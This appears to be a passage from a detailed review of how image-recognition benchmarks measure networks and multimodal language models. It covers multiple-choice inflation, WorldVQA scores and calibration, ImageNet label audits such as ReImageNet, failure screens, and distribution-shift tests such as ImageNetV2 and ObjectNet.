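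The order of the images did affect those two models. When all ten images in a request came from the same class, the models often gave all ten the same label. On 6,250 images, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 75.8 to 86.0 percent and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5 to 77.0 percent. Testing the images class by class would thus overstate both models' accuracy by more than ten points. Chance variation is much smaller. The average over 31 repetitions of one GPT-4o test had a 95 percent margin of error of 0.2 points.

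### Why multiple choice flatters a model

Kisel and colleagues gave each model the same 625 images, one per class, with three kinds of distractor. Some were random class names. Others were class names similar in meaning to the correct one, according to a language model. The hardest were classes that EVA-02, a strong supervised classifier, tends to confuse with the correct class. The last column of the table gives the closed-world score on the same images, where all 999 other classes are distractors.

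| Model | Random (%) | Similar names (%) | Often confused (%) | All 999 others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3 | 93.1 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6 | 92.7 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3 | 88.6 | 79.9 | 42.6 |

All four models score almost perfectly with random distractors, but their scores differ by up to 32 points on the full list. Kisel and colleagues summarise the effect of the hardest distractors as a drop of 10 to 15 percent, although the drop for individual models ranges from 9 points for GPT-4o to 19 for LLaVA-OneVision.

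Blind guessing accounts for some of the inflation, because it succeeds 25 percent of the time with four options. A model can also do well with very coarse knowledge. For example, a model might recognise dogs but be unable to tell any of ImageNet's 120 breeds apart. Given a photograph of a dog and the full list of labels, it would have to guess among the 120 breeds and would be right 0.8 percent of the time. With the correct label and three random distractors, there is a 68 percent chance that none of the distractors is another breed, in which case the model can pick the only dog. Including lucky guesses in the remaining cases, it would score about 83 percent.

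The options also reveal which object the tester has in mind. For the crowded desk labelled "computer mouse", the distractors "trombone", "volcano" and "zebra" would make the choice obvious.

The same process of elimination works even when the official label is wrong. On 88 of the 625 images, the trained annotators' new labels did not include the official one. GPT-4o's score of 99.6 percent allows only two or three misses in total, so it must have chosen the official label on nearly all of these 88. Dozens of the answers counted as correct were therefore probably wrong, and just less implausible than the other options.

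Comparing scores across formats can reverse a ranking. On the 31,250 images, EVA-02 scored 90.1 percent, the image-text model SigLIP 2 scored 84.1 percent, and GPT-4o scored 76.4 percent in its best full-list format. Corrected labels narrow the gap but leave EVA-02 ahead. GPT-4o scored 99.6 percent on multiple choice, and comparing that with EVA-02's 90.1 percent would make GPT-4o look like the better recogniser.

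### When the name has to be exact

A list of classes also settles how specific an answer needs to be. Without one, the tester has to decide whether "dog" is good enough for a photograph of a Bichon Frise. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a test of 3,500 questions about images, counts "dog" as an error because an answer must be at least as specific as the reference answer.

The questions ask for the names of things such as species, buildings, craft objects, vehicles and logos. To test only recognition, the researchers excluded questions that required reading text, arithmetic or several steps of reasoning. They also removed images that closely matched ones in two large public collections of web data, because a model might have been trained on those. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human judgement on 98.1 percent of a sample of 160.

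When the test was released in early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro did best, answering 47.4 percent of the questions correctly. Kimi K2.5 scored 46.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8 percent and GPT-5.2 28.0 percent. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2.5, also created the test. These figures exclude questions about famous people, which several models refuse to answer for privacy reasons.

The scores are low partly by design. Zhou and colleagues put all the candidate questions to five leading models, discarded those that all five answered correctly and randomly removed some of the other easy ones. This is a mild form of failure screen, which makes a test hard by keeping the images that chosen models get wrong. Of the questions that remained, 28 percent were answered correctly by none of the five models. A score of 47 percent on this test therefore doesn't mean that a model misnames about half of the things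 people photograph.

The questions that were hard for models tended to be about things with rare names, judged by how often the words occur in a large vocabulary drawn from image captions. Gemini 3 Pro did best on sports, scoring 59.4 on a measure that combines accuracy with how often the model answers, compared with 45.1 on nature. On nature questions, models often gave a general word such as "flower" where the test required the species. That answer would be enough for many people who show a model a photograph, but not for someone who wants to know whether a plant is poisonous.

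Later models score higher, but their developers ran the tests under different conditions. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1*, a product page for a model released in June 2026, compares the model with its competitors. In its July announcement of Kimi K3, Kimi (2026) gives results for ForceAnswer, a variant that apparently doesn't let a model decline a question.

| Model | Who reported the score, and when | WorldVQA score (%) |
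|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Zhou and colleagues, early 2026 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Zhou and colleagues, early 2026 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Zhou and colleagues, early 2026 | 28.0 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | ByteDance Seed, mid-2026 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ByteDance Seed, mid-2026 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | ByteDance Seed, mid-2026 | 34.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Kimi, July 2026 (ForceAnswer) | 56.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi, July 2026 (ForceAnswer) | 51.0 |
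| GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi, July 2026 (ForceAnswer) | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Kimi, July 2026 (ForceAnswer) | 38.5 |

GPT-5.5 appears twice, with scores four points apart, so small differences between testers' results mean little. Claude Fable 5 scored almost 20 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 declined to answer only 3.4 percent of the original questions, so forcing it to answer could have added at most 3.4 points. Most of the improvement must have another cause, probably better recognition. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* (2026), a page that collects published scores, lists a higher score, 58.1 percent, apparently for StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash in May 2026, but gives no test conditions.

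### How sure the models were

Zhou and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of its answers given with 80 percent confidence are correct. To measure the mismatch, the researchers sorted the N answers into groups Bₘ with similar confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

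ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here acc is the accuracy within a group and conf is its average confidence. The error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size, so a perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest error, at 37.9 percentage points.

Gemini 3 Pro stated a confidence of at least 95 percent on more than 85 percent of the questions, whether or not it was right. If it was as accurate as in the main test, it gave wrong answers with at least 95 percent confidence to at least 37 of every 100 questions. GPT-5.1 was the exception in that it reported low confidence on some questions, although its calibration error was slightly larger than Kimi K2.5's. It also declined to answer 16.3 percent of the questions in the main test.

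The failure screen probably makes this overconfidence look worse than it would be on ordinary images. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 95 percent confidence and gets 950 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a tester then discards 900 of the questions it got right, only 50 of the remaining 100 answers are correct, and the model seems overconfident by 45 percentage points. The results do support the narrower conclusion that when the object is obscure, a confident answer from most of these models gives little assurance that the name is right.

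### Counting and other simple questions

A model that is good at one visual task, such as naming objects, can be poor at another, such as counting them or answering questions about them. Kimi K3 scored nine points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on WorldVQA. But *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Kimi K3*, a July 2026 comparison by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.3 percent on counting and Kimi K3 scored 46.0 percent.

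ByteDance Seed's results show a similar split. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on WorldVQA, at 35.9 and 34.6 percent. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual perception, they scored 22.2 and 55.9 percent, a difference that a single "vision" score would hide.

Access to software tools changes such results considerably. Kimi let models run Python code when it tested them on BabyVision, for example to crop or enlarge part of a picture. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5 percent. On ZeroBench, a set of difficult visual puzzles that Kimi ran both ways, Claude Fable 5 solved 23 percent without Python and 46 percent with it, counting a puzzle as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Some failures may therefore come from examining the image too coarsely, which a closer look can correct.

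Researchers have also assembled questions that are easy for people but hard for models. *WorldBench* (2026) contains 2,000 questions about varied images, written so that leading models would answer them incorrectly. Low scores are therefore guaranteed at first. They show that simple failures exist, which counts against the any-image claim, but they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user will meet one.

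The questions in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came from students on an artificial intelligence course. In October 2025, each student proposed five questions that looked easy for people but that leading models of the time had failed. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that were too hard for people or too easy for models, which left 235. About 43 of these combined an image with a question in words.

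In results from July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 66.9 percent of the image questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 58.7 percent, but there were so few image questions that this gap could easily be chance. Both did much better on text-only questions, scoring about 83 and 84 percent. No model exceeded 60 percent at counting objects in images.

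## Audits of the benchmark labels

Wrong labels can distort a benchmark score in either direction. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test images are labelled incorrectly. A network that identifies every image correctly scores 90 percent. A network that reproduces all 100 wrong labels and misidentifies 100 of the other images also scores 90 percent, although it identifies only 80 percent of the images correctly.

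For images with one object each, the size of the distortion is

score − true accuracy = e × (m − r)

Here, e is the share of images with a wrong label, m is the share of those images on which the network repeats the wrong label, and r is the share of those images on which it names the object correctly. Counting the wrong labels gives e, which is the most the score can be off by. To find out whether the score is too high or too low, researchers have to score the network again on corrected labels.

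### The audits of 2020 to 2022

Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation images using classes that six networks proposed for each image. The researchers kept the original label without a check where every network agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five crowd workers judged up to eight candidate classes side by side. This catches errors such as a school bus labelled "passenger car", because the workers see both names.

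The original labels agreed with the new ones on only 90.02 percent of images. Two networks did slightly better, at 90.55 and 90.54 percent, so by 2020 the best networks matched people's judgement about as well as the original labels did. However, the candidates for the new labels came from networks and the original labels, so the new labels leave out any object missing from both. They also retain any mistake that all six networks shared with the original label.

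Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten test collections, six of them image collections, for wrong labels. A program flagged images for which a network gave the official label a low probability and another class a high one. Five crowd workers then said whether each flagged image showed the official class, the network's suggestion, both or neither.

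On ImageNet, the program flagged 5,440 images, and the researchers counted 2,916 of them as label errors, or 5.8 percent of the validation set. Nobody checked the images it did not flag, so the true number could be higher. But the count also includes 597 images in which most workers saw both classes, so their official labels were incomplete rather than wrong.

Northcutt and colleagues found 15 label errors in MNIST's 10,000 test images and 54 in CIFAR-10's. The best networks misclassify so few CIFAR-10 images that doubtful labels could account for more than half of their mistakes. Larger networks repeated wrong labels more often than smaller ones, although correcting the labels did not change the networks' overall ranking.

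By 2022 the best classifiers disagreed with the labels so rarely that people could examine every disagreement. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) scored a classifier with a top-1 accuracy of 89.5 percent by the multi-label rule on 20,000 validation images. A panel of five of the researchers reviewed its 676 apparent mistakes and decided that 298, or 44 percent, were not clear mistakes, because the answer was acceptable or the label was faulty. In one case the classifier had called a yellow car a taxi, although only its colour marked it as one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same model of car.

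The review raised the classifier's multi-label accuracy from 96.3 to 97.9 percent. Similarly, 92 of a second classifier's 198 new answers were correct or had problematic labels. The same was true of 47 of 100 sampled errors on ImageNetV2. After the corrections, the second classifier scored 98.6 percent, and the best person Shankar and colleagues had tested scored 97.4 percent. On objects alone, that person still scored higher, with 99.0 percent to the classifier's 98.8 percent.

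The first classifier confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog, in 78 percent of its 378 remaining mistakes. The panel rated 41 percent of the mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. For example, the classifier called a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Major mistakes occurred on fewer than 1 percent of the 20,000 images. But the panel reviewed only images on which the classifier and the accepted labels disagreed, so it missed any on which both were wrong in the same way. Its review could therefore raise the classifier's score but was unlikely to lower it.

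In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues wrote a program to sort errors in a similar way and applied it to 962 networks. Objects missing from the original labels accounted for up to 60 percent of a network's top-1 errors. The share of severe errors fell as top-1 accuracy rose, which suggests that top-1 accuracy is still useful for comparing networks even though it understates how often they are right.

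### ReImageNet

In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues released ReImageNet, for which seven annotators examined all 50,000 validation images, whether or not any network disputed the label. The researchers trained the annotators, who were aged 16 to 50, and divided the thousand classes among them in 97 groups of related things. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its pictures, consulted reference works and wrote a definition of each class based on what the pictures showed. For example, the class "ear, spike" officially means a spike of grain, but most of its images show corn on the cob.

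The annotators then drew a box around each object that stood out at first glance and belonged to one of ImageNet's classes. Software suggested boxes and classes, which the annotators could ignore. To check consistency, the researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same images without telling them. The researchers also changed the rules as difficult cases came up. At first they asked for every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

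About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. This figure combines the 3.8 percent of images that contain nothing on the list with the 8.3 percent that show a listed class other than the one in the label. One image labelled "pier", for instance, shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another 33.3 percent of images show several listed classes, and some of these also have wrong labels. Earlier audits put the share of images with several classes between 11.0 and 21.6 percent, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their exhaustive initial labelling.

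The annotators all have a European background and are not experts on wildlife. They had to trace one photograph to a biologist in Utah to correct its label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a similar-looking snake. The software's suggestions may also have influenced them. A second round of checking is still under way. In a pilot study by Kisel and colleagues, annotators looked again at images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their labels, and they adopted or added its answer in about half of the single-label cases, which shows why the second round is needed. These were the most doubtful images, so the error rate across the whole set should be much lower.

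In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared ReImageNet with the earlier relabelling by Beyer and colleagues on 48,912 images. The two differ on whether the original label is right for 14 percent of the images. According to both, 3,008 of the original labels (about 6 percent) are wrong. Another 2,402 are wrong only according to ReImageNet, and another 4,448 only according to the earlier relabelling.

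How accurate a network seems also depends on which corrected labels are used to score it. Volkov and colleagues scored the supervised classifier EVA-02 on three earlier sets of corrected labels and on their own labels for the same collections of images. They left out images that had no valid label in the set being used, so the images compared in each row differ slightly.

| Earlier relabelling | EVA-02's score on its labels (%) | EVA-02's score on ReImageNet's labels (%) |
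|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 96.3 | 91.2 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 84.7 | 91.0 |

The scores on earlier labels span almost 12 points, so a claim about accuracy "on corrected labels" means little unless it names the relabelling.

### Scores on the original and corrected labels

ReImageNet's label corrections barely change EVA-02's score but raise the score of GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, by five points. The figures below exclude images that show nothing on the list of labels. The last two columns use the corrected labels.

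| Model | All images, original labels (%) | All images, corrected labels (%) | One class, original label right (%) | One class, original label wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 | 96.9 | 35.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 86.74 | 88.99 | 94.2 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54 | 77.64 | 80.9 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95 | 77.04 | 78.9 | 45.7 |

The fairest test of the fixed-list claim uses the 28,685 images that show a single listed class and were labelled correctly from the start. EVA-02 misclassifies 3.1 percent of them, or about 890 images. This probably understates its error rate a little, because images that two separate labelling efforts agree on tend to be clear. GPT-5.4 gets 19 percent of the same images wrong, so wrong labels explain only part of its low score. The open-world question format may explain some of the rest.

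On images whose original label is wrong, the order of the models reverses. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, gives the fewest correct answers, as one would expect if it had learned some of the errors in those labels. But no model in the table gets even half of these images right. Many of them may be hard to recognise, and some of the new labels may also be wrong.

### The highest score an honest recogniser could get

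Of the 48,114 images that contain a listed class, 4,150 have a wrong original label. A recogniser that names only what is present can't match any of those labels, so its score on the original labels can be at most

(48,114 − 4,150) / 48,114 = 91.4 percent

Even that figure holds only if it always picks the labelled object in the 15,279 correctly labelled images that show several listed classes. If it picked among those classes at random, it would score about 72 percent.

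EVA-02 scores 91.33 percent, almost exactly the maximum, even though it names something that isn't in the image about 1,390 times when the original label is right. To score this high despite those errors, it must match at least about 1,370 of the 4,150 wrong labels, a third of them. It answers correctly on roughly another 1,400 of the wrongly labelled images. In the formula above, m and r are nearly equal, which is why correcting the labels hardly changes its score.

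A network can repeat wrong labels on test images it has never seen because the organisers labelled the training images in much the same way. If a search for one kind of snake often returns pictures of another, the training and test sets will both contain the mistake, and a network that learns it will score higher. Networks also learn which object the label tends to name when an image contains several. Beyer and colleagues found that two strong networks scored 71 percent on "desktop computer" images, where picking at random among the correct classes would score about 30 percent.

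Memorised copies of the test images are an unlikely explanation. Vasudevan and colleagues found copies of 797 validation images in the training set, but each copy had a different label from the validation image. Removing the copies and retraining left accuracy about the same.

The calculation depends on ReImageNet being right. In some of the 1,370 matches, particularly among the animals, EVA-02 and the original label may be correct and the new annotators mistaken. If a label counts as wrong only when both relabellings reject it, the maximum rises to about 94 percent, and EVA-02's score alone no longer shows that it repeats mistakes.

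### Objects cut out of their pictures

Volkov and colleagues used ReImageNet's boxes to test whether networks could still name objects without most of the surrounding picture. They cut out all 96,051 boxes, which covered a third of the image on average, and had the networks classify each one separately. They also made 38,628 larger crops by extending boxes as far as possible without including another labelled object. These covered 82 percent of the image on average.

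| Model | Whole image (%) | Tight crops (%) | Larger crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4 | 58.0 | 77.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.0 | 71.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4 | 59.7 | 65.8 |

On whole images, EVA-02 scores 16 points higher than Gemma 4, a multimodal language model. On the tight crops, its score drops by 33.5 points, to slightly below Gemma 4's. Its high score therefore depends on images being framed roughly like those it was trained on. This counts against the claim about ordinary photographs, because people also photograph things that are small, off-centre or partly out of the picture.

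The test can't show how much of the loss comes from missing background, because cropping has other effects. It makes the scoring stricter, since each crop has only one accepted answer. Cluttered pictures supply more crops and so count more heavily. Many crops contain so few pixels that the software has to enlarge them, and EVA-02's training did not prepare it for such pictures.

Scoring only the largest box in each image avoids most of the tiny objects, and EVA-02 then loses 10.8 points instead of 33.5. The larger crops restore much of the background, but they also exclude objects whose boxes overlap, so the higher scores on them don't isolate the effect of the background either. A cleaner experiment would keep the object's pixels fixed and change only the background.

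### Errors in tests derived from ImageNet

Many later test sets use ImageNet's classes, and some use its images too. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels are wrong in six of them without relabelling them. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer and counted how often that shared answer contradicted the label. On ImageNet itself, with the corrected labels, this measures how often the two models are wrong together. They treated any excess over that rate in another test set as label error:

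number of wrong labels ≥ (contradiction rate in the new test − rate on ImageNet) × images with a shared answer

For ImageNetV2, the rates are 11.15 and 4.74 percent. Multiplying the difference by the 6,801 images, out of 10,000, on which the models agree gives at least 436 wrong labels. The same method gives at least 433 wrong labels out of 7,500 for ImageNet-A, 2,861 out of 50,889 for ImageNet-Sketch and 436 out of 18,574 for ObjectNet.

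These are lower bounds only if the two models are wrong together no more often on the new images than on ImageNet's. That assumption is doubtful for a test made of misleading pictures, because the same resemblance may well mislead both models, and the method would then count their shared error as a label error. The evidence is better for ImageNetV2, where a separate human relabelling that Guo used found 11.9 percent of the labels wrong, close to the rate for ImageNet itself.

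### What failure screens collect

A failure screen keeps the images on which networks' answers don't match the label, so it also keeps mislabelled images that the networks identify correctly. Guo measured this effect by applying 482 such screens to ImageNet's validation images and checking the images they kept against ReImageNet.

The strictest screen kept only the 1,892 images that all 66 supervised classifiers in the study had misclassified. Of the 1,833 that ReImageNet's annotators were sure about, 61 percent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of all images. With the labels from Beyer and colleagues, the figure was 69 percent.

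The rates are linked by a formula:

θ = πc / f

θ is the share of wrong labels among the surviving images and π is their share among all images. c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and f is the share of all images that survive. In a set of N images, Nπc wrongly labelled images survive out of Nf survivors in total, and dividing one by the other gives θ.

For the strictest screen, π is 11.1 percent, f is about 3.75 percent and c works out at about 21 percent. In a set of 10,000 images, 1,110 would have wrong labels, and about 230 of those would survive the screen. Of the 8,890 correctly labelled images, only about 145, or 1.6 percent, would survive. Wrongly labelled images survive at a much higher rate, so they make up the majority of the images that remain.

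Less strict screens leave a smaller share of wrong labels. Keeping only the images that a single ResNet-50 misclassifies leaves about a quarter of the set, with 28 percent of the labels wrong. Each time the share of images kept halves, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4. A curve fitted to these results predicted the share of wrong labels for screens built from other families of networks to within 2.4 percentage points on average, but only on the same images. For the strictest screen on ImageNetV2, it predicted 46 percent wrong labels, while human relabelling gave 67 percent.

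A further 26 percent of the 1,833 images have a correct label but show several listed objects. Only 204 of the images show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 networks identifies. These make up fewer than 1 in 200 of ImageNet's validation images, which supports the fixed-list claim, although any one network misses many more.

### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard

Careful selection by people can undo much of this effect, as the making of ImageNet-A suggests. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse and downloaded new pictures of them, mostly from websites where users label their own photographs. They discarded any picture that a ResNet-50 recognised in at least one of ten crops. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then chose clear pictures that showed only one class. Of 81,413 dragonfly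 pictures, 8,925 remained after the network filtering and 80 reached the final set.

DenseNet-121, a network of the time, scored about 2 percent on the resulting 7,500 images, while ordinary classifiers usually scored at least 90 percent on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that people would score about 90 percent on these 7,500 images. The best of Guo's 103 networks has since scored 91.5 percent on a sample of 600 of them.

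Guo had one volunteer check 200 ImageNet-A labels without seeing any network's answers. Of the 140 that the volunteer could decide, 10 percent were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. When Guo applied a version of the original screen to ImageNet's own images, without the students' manual selection, 24 percent of the remaining labels were wrong. The manual selection is the most likely reason for the difference. The 10 percent figure is rough, because the share of wrong labels among all 200 could be anywhere from 7 to 37 percent, depending on the 60 images that the volunteer found unclear.

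Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, tested how many failures came from poor framing by showing networks 324 versions of each image, cropped at nine positions and 36 magnifications. ResNet-50 classified 76 percent of ImageNet's images correctly with the standard crop, and 97 percent correctly in at least one version. Some of that gain is luck, since 324 different random guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would include the right one for 32 percent of images. To build the ImageNet-Hard test, they searched seven ImageNet-style collections for images that CLIP misclassified in every version, then removed 2,280 with debatable labels. They estimated that 14.7 percent of the remaining labels were still faulty.

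Guo's figure is much higher. About half of ImageNet-Hard's 10,980 images come from ImageNet, so ReImageNet's labels apply to them directly. Of the 5,464 that Guo could match and that had a firm annotation, 32 percent show none of the classes the test accepts as correct. The volunteer judged 41 percent of labels wrong in a sample from the other sources. This second figure is less reliable, partly because the sample includes photographs from ObjectNet, whose labels record what the photographer had in front of the camera. The volunteer may have failed to recognise some of those objects.

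How much correcting the labels changes scores depends on whether the old labels still count. On the ImageNet half, adding the right classes while still accepting the old ones raises the best network's accuracy from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. Accepting only classes that are present, and leaving out images that show none of the listed classes, raises it from 64.3 to 65.3 percent. With this second method, many answers previously marked wrong count as correct, but 13 percent of those previously marked correct no longer do, because they matched labels for things that were not in the image.

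Some images are hard for networks even when the labels are correct. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirm as showing only the labelled class. On average, 36 other networks scored 22 percent on all 5,735 images and 44 percent on the 444, so wrong labels and images showing more than one class had made these networks look much worse than they were.

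Correcting labels can reverse a conclusion about how well networks cope with unfamiliar images. Effective robustness is the difference between a network's accuracy on such images and the accuracy predicted from its ordinary test results. On ImageNet-Hard's original labels, 22 image-text models had an average effective robustness of −3.7 points, so they did worse than predicted. After Guo's corrections, the average was +2.1 points.

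The reversal depends on the weaker evidence. On the ImageNet images, whose labels people corrected, the average stayed negative, rising from −12.5 to −8.4 points. On the rest, it rose from +6.5 to +14.7 points, but Guo used two multimodal language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to correct those labels. An image-text model had supplied some of the answers these two models chose from, which may have favoured models of the same kind.

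## Newly collected photographs and natural distribution shift

The most direct test of the ordinary-photograph claim is to collect new photographs of the same classes and run existing networks on them. Researchers call the change from old to new photographs a natural distribution shift, because nobody has altered the images. Two teams published such tests in 2019. One repeated ImageNet's collection process as closely as it could, and the other paid people to photograph objects in odd positions around their homes.

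### Repeating ImageNet's collection

Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether years of testing on the same images had inflated the scores. To build ImageNetV2, they searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site that had supplied many of ImageNet's pictures. They considered only pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals, because things like cars and mobile phones have changed. Mechanical Turk workers picked out the correct pictures, as they had for ImageNet, this time working through grids of 48.

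At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for both old and new pictures. For each class, they drew ten new pictures with about the same mix of selection frequencies as the old ones, and removed mistakes by hand. This produced a test set of 10,000 photographs.

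Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 points:

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best model tested | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| AlexNet, a public version of the 2012 network | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors, a method that predates deep networks | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

Chance accounts for about one point at most in a set of this size. Overfitting to the old test images doesn't fit the pattern either. Later networks had the most opportunity to adapt to those images, so their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, each extra point on ImageNet went with slightly more than a point on ImageNetV2, and the ranking of the models hardly changed:

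new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

In a similar repeat of CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points, again with the smallest drops for the best networks. These results leave open the possibility that overfitting lowers every model's accuracy by about the same number of points.

The networks in this experiment date from 2018 or earlier. If the same relationship held for a classifier that scores 91 percent on ImageNet, the highest published score, that classifier would get between 81 and 84 percent of the new photographs right, depending on how the line is extended. This projection is based on models trained only on ImageNet, and models with more varied training data tend to do better.

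### Harder images or a flaw in the matching

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that networks are very sensitive to how people choose test images. They supported this by drawing two more test sets from the same pool of pictures, using different rules:

| Rule for choosing ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
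|---|---|---|
| Match the validation images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Take pictures that at least 70 percent of workers selected | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the pictures that most workers selected | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. This is about as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest networks published after AlexNet.

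The validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below that of the matched set, so the matched set should have been no harder, yet the networks were less accurate on it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this discrepancy to the small number of workers per picture.

Suppose 90 percent of people would recognise a clear picture as its class and 60 percent would recognise an unclear one. If ten workers vote, the clear picture has a 74 percent chance of getting at least nine votes and the unclear one has a 5 percent chance. If unclear pictures are ten times as common in the pool, they make up nearly 40 percent of the pictures with nine or ten votes. ImageNet's validation images had already passed one round of selection, so fewer of them were unclear, and a validation image with nine votes is more likely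 to be clear than a new picture with nine votes. Matching pictures by their votes therefore pairs clear old pictures with new ones whose vote counts were partly due to chance.

To check this, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for ImageNet and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2, so the two sets had not matched. When the researchers weighted the new images to even out the difference, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Estimates from forty judgments are still noisy, and their best correction for that noise reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. They also repeated the original matching with five workers per image instead of ten, and the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, which is consistent with their explanation.

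Both teams agree that ImageNetV2 has harder images, and Engstrom and colleagues explain how they got in. They still disagree about how far the drop reflects badly on the networks. A lower score would be reasonable if the new pictures were less clear to everyone, but the trained people tested by Shankar and colleagues were about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet. The two findings may be compatible, because someone can overlook a picture in a grid of 48 but recognise it when they study it. On that reading, most of the drop comes from pictures that take people more effort and that networks more often get wrong. Faulty labels probably contribute little, since ImageNetV2 has about as many as ImageNet.

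### Household objects in unusual positions

ImageNet's photographs come from people who wanted to share them online. Such people tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid these habits in *ObjectNet*. They asked 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects they owned, following instructions on their phones that randomly combined one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations and one of three viewpoints. An animated box on the screen showed how to position the object. Workers never saw an example of the object, so that they would not look for a typical one.

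The workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000. Nearly a quarter of the submissions were photographs of screens, apparently because the workers did not have the object. The final set covers 313 classes of household object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Most objects are in full view near the centre of the picture, so in those respects the pictures are easier than ImageNet's.

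Six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 classes. ResNet-152 got 29 percent right. Seven people scored about 95 percent, but they only had to say which objects were present in the scene, while a network's top-1 answer had to be the one object the photographer had in mind.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, measured how much of the drop came from other things in the picture. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points compared with the original results, and by 20 to 30 points compared with his own tests on whole photographs. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27 to 70 percent. Even the larger overall gain leaves accuracy well below that on ImageNet.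 Borji also found many photographs in which people struggle to recognise the object, so part of the remaining gap may be unavoidable.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the rooms, rotations and viewpoints. For each class, they ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank over all classes. The top-ranked rooms averaged about 15 points higher than the bottom-ranked ones. The same procedure gave 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. However, ranking produces a gap even when rooms make no difference. Each class has about 41 photographs per room, and with so few, chance alone would separate the best and worst of four rooms by more than 10 points. The figures therefore overstate the effect of the room, and probably of the viewpoint too.

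Retraining gives better evidence that the difficulty was more than an unfamiliar style of photograph that a network could learn from a few examples. The researchers retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the new photographs. ObjectNet's licence forbids anyone else to do this. With eight examples per class, accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29 to 39 percent, and with 64 it reached 50 percent. On 11 other image collections, eight examples per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average.

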